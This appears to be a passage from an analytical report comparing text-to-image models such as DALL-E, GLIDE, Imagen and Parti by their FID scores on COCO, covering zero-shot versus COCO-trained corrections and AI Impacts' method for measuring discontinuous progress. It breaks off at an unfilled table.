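Yu and colleagues trained Parti at four sizes on the same data. The zero-shot FID was 14.10 with 350 million parameters, 10.71 with 750 million, 8.10 with 3 billion and 7.23 with 20 billion. The 750-million version has a sixteenth as many parameters as DALL-E, yet its score is less than half of DALL-E's. Increasing the size improved Parti's score, but size can't account for the improvement since DALL-E. Parti was trained on far more data than DALL-E and used a better tokenizer and guidance.

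### Models that remove noise

GLIDE offers the cleanest comparison with DALL-E because Nichol and colleagues trained it on the same dataset of 250 million image-caption pairs with roughly the same amount of computation. A network with 3.5 billion parameters generates a 64 × 64 image, and another with 1.5 billion enlarges it to 256 × 256. In the larger network, about 1.2 billion parameters encode the caption and the other 2.3 billion process the image. The image layers can use the encoding of each word of the caption at every denoising step.

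More data or computation therefore can't explain the fall from about 27.5 to 12.24 in December 2021. The remaining candidates are diffusion itself, guidance, and the absence of DALL-E's lossy tokens. We can't separate their effects from these two scores alone, but results from other models suggest that much of the fall may have come from guidance, a better way of sampling from a model. Adding guidance lowered Make-A-Scene's FID from 14.45 to 7.55. Latent Diffusion's fell from 23.31 to 12.63 when guidance was applied to the same trained model.

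DALL-E 2 reuses GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter design but puts CLIP's encoding of an image between the caption and the picture. It generates an image in four steps:

1. CLIP encodes the caption.
2. A network with 1 billion parameters, called the prior, generates the CLIP encoding of an image that would suit the caption. It does this twice, and the system keeps the encoding that matches the caption better.
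3. The decoder, the part taken from GLIDE, turns that encoding into a 64 × 64 image.
4. One network with 700 million parameters enlarges the image to 256 × 256, and another with 300 million enlarges it to 1024 × 1024.

The prior is useful because a caption such as "a vase of roses" fits many different pictures. The prior produces an encoding that outlines one of them, and the decoder fills in the details. Ramesh and colleagues tested two kinds of prior, and the choice made little difference to the score: a diffusion prior gave the published 10.39 and an autoregressive one gave 10.63. They trained the prior, decoder and enlarging networks on DALL-E's 250 million pairs. CLIP was trained on about 650 million images, so DALL-E 2 indirectly drew on more data than GLIDE.

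DALL-E 2's FID of 10.39 comes from the research version of the model. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a production version with a modified architecture, a larger dataset filtered for attractive images, and a longer training run. That version impressed the public and produced the showcase pictures at the front of their paper. Its FID could be lower or higher. Filtering for attractive images might well worsen it, since COCO's photographs are mostly ordinary snapshots.

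Imagen uses neither CLIP nor a prior. Its text encoder is T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters trained only on text. Saharia and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained three diffusion models to use its output. The first, with 2 billion parameters, generates a 64 × 64 image, and the other two, with 600 million and 400 million, enlarge it. These two also use the caption, whereas DALL-E 2's enlarging models use only the smaller image. The training data contained about 860 million image-text pairs, a little over half of them from Google's internal collections.

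Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the text encoder improved the results more than enlarging the image network. On COCO, however, a version with CLIP's text encoder had about the same FID as the version with T5-XXL. COCO's captions are short and mostly describe everyday scenes, so a stronger text encoder may not help much with them. A model could therefore get better at understanding complicated prompts while its COCO score barely changed.

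### The conflicting scores for DALL-E

DALL-E's FID, the starting point of the zero-shot record, differs between papers. Saharia and colleagues list it as 17.89. In the LAFITE paper, Zhou and colleagues list it as 27.5, next to an Inception Score of 17.9. The papers on GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Parti all give about 28, which could be 27.5 rounded up. Gafni and colleagues list 34.60, but that score is presumably for their own 4-billion-parameter version of DALL-E, which they trained with a different tokenizer.

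In the original DALL-E paper, Ramesh and colleagues plotted the FID on a chart without stating the number, and described it as "within 2 points of the best prior approach". They compared DALL-E with AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN, but left out XMC-GAN, whose FID of 9.33 had been published a month earlier.

Neither candidate seems to fit the phrase when compared with DF-GAN's published score of 21.42. A score of 27.5 would be about six points worse, and 17.89 would be more than three points better. However, the DALL-E team ran DM-GAN's FID code on all the models, so their figures for the GANs may differ from the published ones. When other teams re-measured the GANs, DM-GAN scored 24.24 and 27.34, and DF-GAN scored 33.29. If the best earlier model scored 25.5 or more in the DALL-E team's test, 27.5 fits the phrase.

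No plausible re-measurement of the three GANs would reconcile a score of 17.89 for DALL-E with its developers' statement that it came within 2 points of the best of them. One of the GANs would have to score below 20, and their lowest published score is 21.42. If DALL-E had beaten all three on FID without training on COCO, its developers would surely have said so.

OpenAI's later papers also support the higher score. The GLIDE and DALL-E 2 papers both report about 28 for DALL-E, and Aditya Ramesh, the first author of the DALL-E paper, is an author of both. His team had the original data and no obvious reason to make its own earlier model look ten points worse.

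The most likely explanation is that someone copied DALL-E's Inception Score into the FID column, since 17.89 rounds to the 17.9 that Zhou and colleagues list, though no source confirms this. The Imagen paper contains other small errors. Its introduction gives GLIDE's FID as 12.4, while its table has the correct 12.24, and one percentage from its human ratings is 39.2 in the text and 39.5 in the table.

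Using the wrong value for DALL-E, 17.89 instead of 27.5, would make progress look slower and smoother. From DALL-E in February 2021 to Imagen in May 2022, the score would appear to fall to 7.27 by a factor of about 2.1 per year instead of 2.9. The drop from DALL-E to GLIDE, which scored 12.24, would shrink even more, from a factor of 2.25 to 1.46, small enough to be a difference in measurement. CogView and LAFITE would also appear to score worse than DALL-E. Anyone who takes the zero-shot column from the Imagen paper, a natural source for these scores, could conclude that nothing unusual happened in December 2021.

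### Guidance and reranking behind each score

Each score depends on how the developers sampled from their model as well as on the model itself.

| Model | Parameters used at 256 × 256 | Training pairs | Guidance weight | Images generated per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 12 billion | 250 million | No guidance | 512 |
| GLIDE | 5 billion | 250 million | 1.5 | 1 |
| Make-A-Scene | 4 billion | 35 million | Guidance on both layout and image tokens | 1 |
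| DALL-E 2 | 5.2 billion, plus CLIP | 250 million, plus CLIP's data | 1.25 in the decoder | 1, from the better of two encodings |
| Imagen | 2.6 billion, plus T5-XXL | 860 million | 1.35, then 8.0 when enlarging | 1 |
| Parti | 20 billion | About 4.8 billion | 1.2 | 16 |

These counts exclude the tokenizers and the reranking models. They also exclude the networks that enlarge pictures beyond 256 × 256, because the FID test does not use them.

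With 512 candidates for each of 30,000 captions, DALL-E's reranking required more than 15 million images, compared with 480,000 for Parti. Ramesh and colleagues found that DALL-E's FID improved clearly as the number of candidates rose to 32 and only slowly after that. Since reranking helped, DALL-E's score with one image per caption must have been worse than 27.5. GLIDE, which generated only one image per caption, therefore improved on DALL-E by more than the published scores show.

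Reranking probably helped Parti's score too, but Yu and colleagues do not report an FID without it. They ranked the 16 candidates with CoCa, a separate model that scores how well an image matches its caption. Imagen used no reranking, so its 7.27 is arguably the more impressive result. The Parti team also used 30,000 reference photographs, while the Imagen team used the whole validation set. This difference alone might shift an FID by more than the 0.04 between the two models' scores.

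Differences in how teams prepared the real images also affect comparisons with the GANs. COCO's photographs are mostly rectangular, but the models generate squares. Nichol and colleagues cropped the validation photographs to a central square, as the DALL-E team had done, and they point out that most earlier text-to-image work squeezed the whole photograph into a square instead. For a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, cropping removes a quarter of the width, while squeezing keeps everything but makes people and objects a quarter narrower. A model would probably look worse if it learned from cropped images and was compared with squeezed photographs, or the other way round. The two columns in later papers' tables therefore differ in image preparation as well as in whether the models trained on COCO.

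### Why the best FID may not give the best pictures

Make-A-Scene and Parti use the same guidance formula as the diffusion models but apply it to the logits instead of the noise estimates. Suppose the next token in Make-A-Scene, for a patch of lawn, can be either green or brown. With the caption, the logits are 2 for green and 1 for brown; without it, both are 1. A weight of w = 3 raises green's logit to 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 and leaves brown's at 1. The network samples green 73% of the time at w = 1, 77% at w = 1.2 and 95% at w = 3. A person who asked for a lawn would probably be happy with green every time. But if about a quarter of the real photographs with such captions show brown grass, a high weight leaves out most of the brown lawns.

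FID penalizes that loss of variety, but a person looking at one picture can't notice it. A made-up example with one feature per image shows how FID can get worse even as individual pictures improve. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 across the real images. At a low guidance weight, many generated images have small flaws that move the mean to 0.6, but the standard deviation is a realistic 1.9. The FID is 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37. At a high weight, the flaws mostly disappear and the mean is 0.2, but the images are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The FID nearly doubles, to 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.

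GLIDE's FID was best at a guidance weight of 1.5, but human raters preferred its images at 3.0. Nichol and colleagues used 1.5 for the published FID of 12.24 and 3.0 for the sample pictures in their paper, so 12.24 is not the FID for the setting that produced those pictures.

Ramesh and colleagues also chose DALL-E 2's settings separately for the FID and for the comparisons by human raters. They reported the FID using the settings for the prior that gave the lowest score, and chose settings for the human comparisons with an automatic predictor of which images people would find more realistic.

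Raising the guidance weight also hurts some models more than others. As the weight rises, GLIDE's pictures for a caption converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. DALL-E 2 keeps more variety because its prior fixes the content of each picture before guidance acts on the decoder. Ramesh and colleagues found that raising the weight hurt GLIDE's FID much more than DALL-E 2's. The gap between GLIDE's 12.24 and DALL-E 2's 10.39 therefore applies only at the low weights that favour FID, and would be wider at the higher weights that people prefer.

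High weights can also damage individual images, so raising the weight does not simply trade variety for quality. In Imagen, high weights pushed pixel values outside the range of the training data, which made the colours garish. Saharia and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the values at every denoising step, a method called dynamic thresholding. It made images more realistic at high weights, especially very high ones. Imagen's record FID comes from a base weight of only 1.35, where there was much less distortion to correct.

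## Correcting for the change from COCO-trained to zero-shot models

Training on COCO gives a model an advantage on the COCO test, so XMC-GAN's 9.33 and DALL-E 2's 10.39 should not be plotted on one chart without some correction. Four systems have scores both with and without access to COCO, which give a rough idea of the size of the advantage. It can be expressed as a zero-shot penalty, which is a model's zero-shot FID divided by its FID when trained on COCO. A model that scores 12 without COCO and 6 with it has a penalty of 2.

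Dividing works better than subtracting because the scores are at such different levels. LAFITE's COCO-trained score is almost 19 points lower than its zero-shot score. Subtracting that difference from Imagen's zero-shot score of 7.27 would give a negative number, which FID can't be.

### Why training on COCO lowers FID

To get a good FID, a model has to produce the same mixture of pictures as COCO. The caption "a dog on a couch" could describe a studio portrait, a cartoon or a furniture advert, and a model trained on the web has learned from all of these. A model trained on COCO has mostly learned from casual snapshots, so it produces a snapshot. All of these pictures might be good and match the caption, but only the snapshot helps the FID.

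The most direct evidence comes from *Re-Imagen* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022). Its model follows Imagen's design but first searches a collection of captioned images for the two whose captions best match the request, based on shared words. The network then uses those two images as it removes the noise. Because the collection is separate from the network, the team could swap collections without retraining. Re-Imagen scored 5.25 when it searched COCO's training set and 6.88 when it searched LAION-400M, the public web collection.

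Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of retrieving from COCO mainly to what they call "style knowledge". COCO's captions rarely mention unusual objects that the model would need to look up, so the retrieved images mostly show it what a COCO photograph looks like. Without retrieval, the sample images were still high quality but looked less like COCO.

The advantage did not carry over to WikiImages, a set of pictures from Wikimedia Commons that mostly show particular places and things. Re-Imagen scored 5.88 there with the dataset's own training images and 5.80 with LAION. A caption about a named church needs a picture of that church, and a huge web collection is more likely to contain one. COCO's captions require less knowledge of particular places and things, so more of the score depends on style.

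The arrangement of objects also affects FID. Make-A-Scene normally generates its own scene layout, and its COCO-trained version scores 7.55 that way. When Gafni and colleagues gave the same network layouts presumably taken from the validation photographs, so that objects were placed as in the real images, the FID fell to 4.69.

Some of the advantage lies in detail that people may hardly notice. Zhou and colleagues calculated FID for LAFITE after blurring both the real and the generated images by increasing amounts. Their results allow a comparison between the zero-shot version, trained on 3.3 million captioned web images, and a version trained on COCO's photographs without the captions:

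| Blur radius | Zero-shot LAFITE | LAFITE trained on COCO's photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.94 | 18.04 |
| 1 | 22.97 | 17.80 |
| 2 | 18.70 | 17.68 |
| 4 | 15.72 | 16.16 |
| 8 | 14.79 | 14.52 |

The nine-point gap shrinks to one point at a radius of 2 and disappears at 4. This suggests that LAFITE learned mainly fine texture from COCO's photographs, and less about their subjects or framing. The comparison is imperfect because only the zero-shot version was trained on real captions, which may have made up for some of its unfamiliarity with COCO's scenes.

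COCO's captions seem to help LAFITE even more than its photographs do. With the same version of CLIP throughout, the FID is 26.94 for the zero-shot model, 18.04 for the model trained on COCO's photographs, and 8.62 for the model trained on both the photographs and captions. The photographs account for a factor of 1.5 and the captions for a factor of 2.1. Part of the second factor may have little to do with COCO, because the version without captions learned from noisy substitutes and was then tested on real captions, which would be a handicap on any dataset.

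The advantage can be much larger on a narrower dataset. Ramesh and colleagues tested DALL-E on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and its FID was nearly 40 points worse than the best earlier model's. They suggest that a general model is less likely to compare well on such specialised images. COCO's everyday scenes are closer to what a web-trained model has seen, so its disadvantage there should be smaller.

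### Four systems with both kinds of score

| System | Zero-shot FID | FID with access to COCO | Ratio | What the COCO version had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 26.94 | 8.12 | 3.3 | COCO instead of web data, and a stronger CLIP |
| Parti | 7.23 | 3.22 | 2.2 | Further training on COCO |
| Make-A-Scene | 11.84 | 7.55 | 1.6 | COCO as well as web data |
| Re-Imagen | 6.88 | 5.25 | 1.3 | COCO images to consult, but no training on them |

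Both scores in each row come from the same team, so a difference of more than about 10% is probably real. All four differences are well above that, but they do not measure quite the same thing.

LAFITE's ratio of 3.3 is slightly too high, because only the COCO-trained version used the stronger CLIP. With the usual CLIP, the ratio falls to 3.1. More importantly, the zero-shot model was trained only on web images and the other only on COCO, so the ratio measures the effect of replacing one training set with another, whereas Parti's measures the effect of adding COCO to a model already trained on web images.

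Adding COCO to a model's training is also the more relevant comparison for Imagen, because nobody would train a model that large on COCO alone. Parti is also close to Imagen in date and zero-shot score. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Parti on Localized Narratives, whose descriptions are about four times as long as COCO's. This lowered its FID on that dataset from 15.97 to 8.39, a factor of 1.9, so the large benefit of fine-tuning was not limited to COCO.

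Make-A-Scene's ratio of 1.6 probably understates the penalty, because the zero-shot version's tokenizers had apparently already been trained on COCO's photographs. It is also unclear how much COCO training the other version had. Gafni and colleagues describe the two versions as trained with and without COCO's training set, while Chen and colleagues list that version's 7.55 as the score of a fine-tuned model. If the team only mixed COCO into the 35 million web pairs, it would have been a small part of the training, but fine-tuning on it at the end would have given it much more influence.

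Re-Imagen scored 5.25 without training on COCO, although Chen and colleagues list that score in the same column as the fine-tuned Parti's 3.22. Its two scores differ only in where it retrieved examples, which makes this the cleanest of the four comparisons. However, the comparison measures the effect of two COCO examples per caption, which is probably smaller than that of training on the whole set. The ratio of 1.3 is therefore better treated as a low estimate of the zero-shot penalty than as the penalty itself. A smaller version of Re-Imagen has nearly the same ratio, with scores of 7.32 and 5.73.

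### What Imagen might have scored

Dividing published zero-shot scores by the four ratios suggests what the models might have scored with access to COCO. The table uses unrounded ratios.

| Model | Published zero-shot FID | Re-Imagen's ratio | Make-A-Scene's ratio | Parti's ratio | LAFITE's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 27.5 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| GLIDE | 12.24 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
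| DALL-E 2 | 10.39 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Imagen | 7.27 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Imagen's corrected FID is between 2.2 and 5.5, or between 2.2 and 4.6 without Re-Imagen's ratio. The correction also shows how DALL-E 2 could score worse than XMC-GAN and still be an advance, since every ratio brings its FID below XMC-GAN's 9.33. The size of the improvement is less certain. Parti's ratio makes it a factor of 2, which is more than differences in measurement are likely to explain, but Make-A-Scene's ratio makes it only 1.4, which they could explain.

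The low end of Imagen's range is hard to believe. Gafni and colleagues compared COCO's training photographs with its validation photographs and got an FID of 2.47, which they call a loose practical lower bound. At 2.2, Imagen's pictures would be closer to the validation photographs than the training photographs are. Another team's code might give a different bound, but a penalty much above 2.9 (7.27 ÷ 2.47) seems unrealistic for Imagen. LAFITE had far more room to improve, so its penalty could be larger.

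One way to allow for this is to measure every score from the bound of 2.47 instead of from zero. LAFITE's zero-shot score is then 24.47 above the bound and its COCO-trained score 5.65 above it, a ratio of 4.3. The ratio is 1.8 for Make-A-Scene, 6.3 for Parti and 1.6 for Re-Imagen. Imagen's 7.27 is 4.80 above the bound. Dividing 4.80 by each of these ratios and adding 2.47 back gives a range of 3.2 to 5.5. The high end is almost unchanged, but no estimate now falls below the bound.

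This second range is more plausible, but it isn't a measurement of Imagen, and four systems are too few to show what determines the penalty. The four are a small GAN, two autoregressive models and Re-Imagen, a diffusion model that uses retrieval. Each had a different kind of access to COCO, and only Re-Imagen shares Imagen's design. An average of their ratios would look more precise than the single scores but would be no more informative about Imagen.

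The penalty might also shrink as models and their training sets grow, because a collection of several billion pictures contains many ordinary snapshots and a large network can learn their look. LAFITE, which has by far the fewest trainable parameters of the four systems and the smallest training set, does have the largest plain ratio. But Parti has a larger ratio than Make-A-Scene despite having five times the parameters and more than a hundred times the data. When the scores are measured from the bound of 2.47, Parti's ratio is the largest of the four. This reversal is fragile, because the fine-tuned Parti is only 0.75 above the bound, so a slightly lower bound would change its ratio a lot. The two sizes of Re-Imagen don't show any shrinkage either. A larger model's images may resemble COCO more closely before fine-tuning, but the model may also learn more from the fine-tuning.

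If a single guess is necessary, Parti's ratio gives the best one, about 3.2 for Imagen. But Parti has a measured COCO-trained score of 3.22 from a month after Imagen, so a chart of COCO-trained models can use that score for mid-2022 instead of a guess for Imagen.

### The case that the zero-shot models had the advantage

So far, the correction assumes that not training on COCO handicapped the zero-shot models. A critic could reply that they had a much bigger advantage. DALL-E trained on 250 million captioned images, about 3,000 times as many as the photographs in COCO's training set, and some of them came from the same source as COCO's. XMC-GAN had to learn what a giraffe looks like from the few in COCO. On this view, the labels "COCO-trained" and "zero-shot" obscure the fact that the zero-shot models had more of nearly everything, and dividing their scores by 2 or 3 gives them a second advantage.

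The difference in the quantity of training data is a good reason not to treat the corrected scores as a comparison of methods. XMC-GAN might have done much better with 250 million images, but nobody has tried it. However, the record is the best score anyone had achieved by a given date, and collecting more data is one way people achieved it. The later COCO-trained entries, such as Make-A-Scene and Parti, also used web data.

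More data does not automatically make up for not training on COCO, either. LAFITE's web collection has about 40 times as many images as COCO's training set, yet training on it gave a much worse FID than training on COCO. Zhou and colleagues also trained LAFITE on the web collection and then on COCO's photographs without captions. Compared with training on those photographs from scratch, this improved one version's FID from 26.56 to 17.44 and worsened the other's from 18.04 to 20.89, so the best score improved by only about 3%. LAFITE is far smaller than DALL-E, so these results don't show what training on 250 million images would do, but they do show that the kind of data matters as well as the amount.

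The overlap with COCO may be more serious, because it could mean that the zero-shot scores were not really zero-shot. To measure it, Ramesh and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise duplicates and used it to find the closest training image to each validation image. They then sorted the matches by closeness and chose a cut-off by eye. They preferred to discard some images that were not duplicates rather than miss real ones, so the resulting figure of 21% is more likely to be too high than too low.

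"Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation" reports that DALL-E's FID barely changed without the duplicates, but this result is less reassuring than it sounds. The duplicates were removed from the validation photographs used for comparison, but not from DALL-E's training data. FID does not match individual pictures with one another. If DALL-E had memorised the 8,500 duplicates and produced copies of them, the copies would still resemble the other 79% of the validation set, because all of the photographs come from the same collection. The FID would therefore stay low after the duplicates were removed. Only retraining DALL-E without them could show how much they helped, and that would have been very expensive.

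There are better reasons to think the overlap had little effect. The duplicates made up only about one in 29,000 of DALL-E's training images, and they came without the COCO captions that helped LAFITE so much. DALL-E's training data also contained about 12% of the bird photographs, but its FID on them was still nearly 40 points worse than the best earlier model's. Including part of a dataset in a huge training collection evidently helps much less than training on that dataset specifically.

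GLIDE and DALL-E 2 trained on the same data, and removing the overlapping photographs raised each model's score by about 5%. Nichol and colleagues point out that a smaller comparison set raises FID anyway, which could explain most of GLIDE's increase. These checks share the weakness of the original check. "GLIDE (filtered)" is unrelated to them; it is a small model that OpenAI released after removing pictures of people and some violent images from its training data.

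The 21% figure applies only to that one dataset. Make-A-Scene's web data includes another selection from YFCC100M, the collection that COCO came from, but Gafni and colleagues describe no search for duplicates. Imagen and Parti trained on other collections, so their overlap with COCO could be larger or smaller. Zhou and colleagues state that LAFITE's web images did not overlap with COCO. A model that saw COCO's photographs during web training would improve less with later training on COCO. This may be why, of the three systems that trained on COCO, LAFITE has the largest ratio and Make-A-Scene, with the most obvious routes for COCO's photographs to get into its web data, has the smallest.

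Any overlap therefore makes the correction smaller, but Parti's results suggest that it does not eliminate the correction. Parti's zero-shot score of 7.23 already reflects any COCO photographs among its billions of training images, and fine-tuning on COCO still cut the FID by more than half. The correction would disappear only if Imagen had learned nearly everything useful about COCO from the web, which Parti plainly had not. Re-Imagen, which shares Imagen's design, also benefited more from COCO's images than from LAION's.

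### Which way a mixed chart is wrong

If a chart of the best score to date uses the zero-shot score of every model that has one, progress seems to slow after XMC-GAN. The record goes from XMC-GAN's 9.33 in January 2021 to LAFITE's 8.12, if its COCO-trained score is allowed, and then to Imagen's 7.27 in May 2022. DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 never appear because none of them beat the record when it came out. Saharia and colleagues could rightly say that Imagen outperformed even the models trained on COCO, but the chart would show only a 22% improvement on XMC-GAN in sixteen months.

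The mixed chart almost certainly understates the progress between the COCO-trained GANs and the zero-shot models. All four systems did better with access to COCO, and the way FID works gives good reason to expect this. With COCO training, Imagen should therefore score below its uncorrected 7.27, but how far below is much less certain because the plausible corrections range from a factor of 1.3 to nearly 3.

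A chart that instead plots the best-known models by date shows a false setback. The score rises from XMC-GAN's 9.33 to DALL-E's 27.5 within a month, then falls steeply to Imagen's 7.27. The fall reflects real improvement among zero-shot models, but much of it only reverses the rise caused by the switch to zero-shot testing.

Keeping the two kinds of score on separate charts avoids both mistakes, but the charts differ on when progress happened. LAFITE, Make-A-Scene and Parti appear on both. From LAFITE (November 2021) to Make-A-Scene (March 2022), the zero-shot FID improved by a factor of 2.3 and the COCO-trained FID by only 1.08. From Make-A-Scene to Parti (June 2022), the zero-shot FID improved by a factor of 1.6 and the COCO-trained FID by 2.3. Over the whole period, the zero-shot FID improved by a factor of 3.7 and the COCO-trained FID by 2.5. Dividing every zero-shot score by a constant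 would not remove this difference, because it would shift that chart down without changing its shape.

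## Fitting the earlier trend and measuring the departure from it

XMC-GAN and GLIDE each cut the best earlier score on their own chart by more than half. Whether either step was a jump depends on how fast scores had been falling before it. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, measures such a step in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI, and it has applied this method to ship sizes and chess programs, among other subjects.

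### How to measure a jump in years

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the shape of the earlier trend. A linear trend changes by a fixed amount each year, and an exponential one by a fixed percentage.
2. Work out the average yearly rate between the trend's first and last points, ignoring the points in between.
3. Divide the new step by that rate. The result is the number of years of earlier progress that the step contains.
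4. Subtract the years that passed since the last point. What remains is the discontinuity size.

For an FID that falls by a fixed percentage a year, the calculation is

r = ln(F_first ÷ F_last) ÷ (t_last − t_first)

discontinuity size = ln(F_last ÷ F_new) ÷ r − (t_new − t_last)

where F is a score, t is its date and r is the earlier rate. Suppose the best FID fell from 40 to 20 in four years, and a year later a new model scores 5. The earlier trend halved the FID every four years. Going from 20 to 5 takes two halvings, or eight years of progress, and one year passed, so the new model is seven years ahead.

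Because of the subtraction in the last step, rapid progress that only makes up for a long pause before it does not count as a jump.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. Researchers use their judgement to decide this and to choose where the trend starts, which need not be the first point in the data. The method requires at least two data points before the new one.

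Discontinuities of ten years or more are often not robust. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 such discontinuities, only 20 of which were robust. The group had picked trends that it expected to contain discontinuities, so these numbers probably overstate how often they happen.

The closest precedent for the COCO scores is in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. It mislabeled 16.4% of them, while every entry in the previous two years had mislabeled at least 25%. AlexNet, which many people remember as the start of modern AI, was only 3 years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, 4 years on the logarithm of the error, and 6 years on its inverse. AI Impacts described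 the shape of the earlier curve as "entirely ambiguous" because there had been only two earlier competitions.

### XMC-GAN's step in the COCO-trained series

OpenCodePapers' *text to image generation on coco*, an online list of results, gives exact posting dates for most of the models. For StackGAN, AttnGAN, DF-GAN, DALL-E and Parti, the middle of the month of first posting is close enough, since an error of two weeks changes every result except GLIDE's by a few months at most.

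The list dates StackGAN to October 2017, when the StackGAN++ paper appeared, rather than to the model's own first posting. Using the October 2017 date would make the GANs' progress span a shorter period, and XMC-GAN's step would look smaller, at 1.5 years instead of 2.0.

The table shows how far each COCO-trained model with at least two predecessors departs from the earlier trend, which starts at StackGAN. The departures are measured on a logarithmic scale and calculated from unrounded figures.

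| Model | FID | Years since the previous record | Years of progress in the step | Discontinuity size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | 32.64 | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| OP-GAN | 24.70 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DF-GAN | 21.42 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| XMC-GAN | 9.33 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| LAFITE | 8.12 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Make-A-Scene | 7.55 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Parti, fine-tuned | 3.22 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

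Only XMC-GAN and the fine-tuned Parti are well ahead of the trend, and neither is close to ten years ahead. The other five models are within a few months of the trend or behind it. OpenCodePapers also lists a January 2019 variant of AttnGAN that scored 33.35, slightly better than the original. Including it would change only DM-GAN's row, because the method uses only the ends of the trend.

XMC-GAN's two-year lead over the earlier trend depends heavily on including StackGAN, though. FID fell by an average of 29% a year from StackGAN to DF-GAN, but well over half of the drop in log FID came in the eleven months between StackGAN and AttnGAN. From AttnGAN to DF-GAN, FID fell by only 17% a year. Measured against that slower trend, XMC-GAN is 4.1 years ahead.

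The slower trend fits the later GANs better. It predicts 24.8 for OP-GAN, which scored 24.70, whereas the trend from StackGAN predicts 54 for AttnGAN, which scored 35.49. A forecaster in late 2020 who looked at the previous three years would probably have assumed a fall of about 17% a year. But FID also fell by a factor of 2.1 from StackGAN to AttnGAN, nearly as much as the factor of 2.3 for XMC-GAN. Starting the trend after one big step makes the next look more unusual than it was. Both starting points are defensible, and AI Impacts' rules do not determine which to use.

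The disputed GAN scores raise the result slightly. In the re-measured scores that Zhang and colleagues used in the XMC-GAN paper, FID fell by 14% a year from AttnGAN (33.10) to OP-GAN (24.70), which puts XMC-GAN 5.3 years ahead of that trend. Including DF-GAN's score of 21.42 reduces the lead to 4.8 years.

Two outside sets of measurements also give this re-measured rate some support. Hinz and colleagues and Seshadri and Ravindran differ by 11% in their FID scores for AttnGAN and DM-GAN, but both pairs of scores imply a fall of 13% a year between the two models. An error in the measuring code that shifts all of a team's scores by the same proportion doesn't affect the rate, but taking the first point of a trend from one team and the last from another distorts it.

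FID scores from different teams can differ by a factor of about 1.56 for equally good models. Shifting XMC-GAN's 9.33 up or down by that factor gives a lead of about one to eight years, depending on the trend. The step was therefore probably ahead of the trend, and on a logarithmic scale it was almost certainly less than ten years ahead.

### Parti against the previous record and against the GAN trend

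The fine-tuned Parti is the best 2022 model to compare with the GANs because it also trained on COCO, so its score needs no correction. But it had billions of web images to train on too, so the comparison is between the best systems of two periods rather than between two methods.

Measured against the previous record, Make-A-Scene's 7.55, Parti is 1.7 years ahead if the trend starts at StackGAN and 2.2 years ahead if it starts at AttnGAN. Parti scored 3.22 in June 2022, whereas extending the GANs' trends from before XMC-GAN to that date gives an expected FID of 11.5, 15.3 or 16.7, depending on the starting point and the scores used.

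| Model | Lead over the trend from StackGAN (years) | Lead over the trend from AttnGAN (years) | Lead on the re-measured scores (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| LAFITE | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Make-A-Scene | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Parti, fine-tuned | 3.8 | 8.5 | 11.0 |

The two measures differ for two reasons. The comparison with the previous record counts only Parti's improvement from 7.55 to 3.22, while the comparison with the GAN trend also includes the lead that XMC-GAN already had over that trend. The second reason is that the average rate of improvement since StackGAN had risen from 29% to 35% a year by March 2022, because it now included XMC-GAN's result, and at a faster rate the same improvement equals fewer years of progress.

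The previous record is the proper comparison for judging whether Parti itself was a jump, while the GAN trend is better for measuring how wrong a forecast made in 2020 would have been by 2022.

In the column for the trend from AttnGAN, the lead stays at about four years from XMC-GAN to Make-A-Scene, then doubles. FID fell by 17% a year from AttnGAN to DF-GAN and by 16% a year from XMC-GAN to Make-A-Scene. The scores of XMC-GAN, LAFITE and Make-A-Scene are within a factor of 1.24 of one another, which is too close for measurements by three different teams to establish a rate. If the 16% figure is nonetheless right, XMC-GAN shifted the whole curve down in one step, and progress then continued at its old pace until Parti.

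Parti's score is 11.0 years ahead of the earlier trend, which exceeds AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. The discontinuity would not count as robust, because the trend is based on only three GAN scores over two years and extrapolated another two and a half years. If Parti's score were 1.56 times as high, the lead would fall to 8.0 years.

### Imagen on the mixed chart

On a chart that combines the two kinds of score, Imagen is the first zero-shot model to set a record, beating Make-A-Scene's 7.55 by 0.28. At the average rate of progress since StackGAN, an improvement of that size takes about one month. Imagen came two months after Make-A-Scene, so it is very slightly behind the trend. A reader who applied AI Impacts' method to this chart without any correction would conclude that nothing unusual happened in May 2022.

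Imagen may not have held the record. OpenCodePapers lists an FID of 6.29 for TLDM, from a paper first posted in February 2022. That date is for the paper, not the score, and Saharia and colleagues still cited Make-A-Scene as the state of the art for COCO training in May, so the 6.29 was probably added in a later version. If the score was public in February, Parti's lead over the previous record falls from 1.7 years to 1.1.

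Comparing Imagen with the earlier GAN trend gives it a larger lead, and dividing its score by the zero-shot penalty makes the lead larger still:

| Ratio used to correct Imagen's 7.27 | Lead over the trend from StackGAN (years) | Lead over the trend from AttnGAN (years) | Lead on the re-measured scores (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
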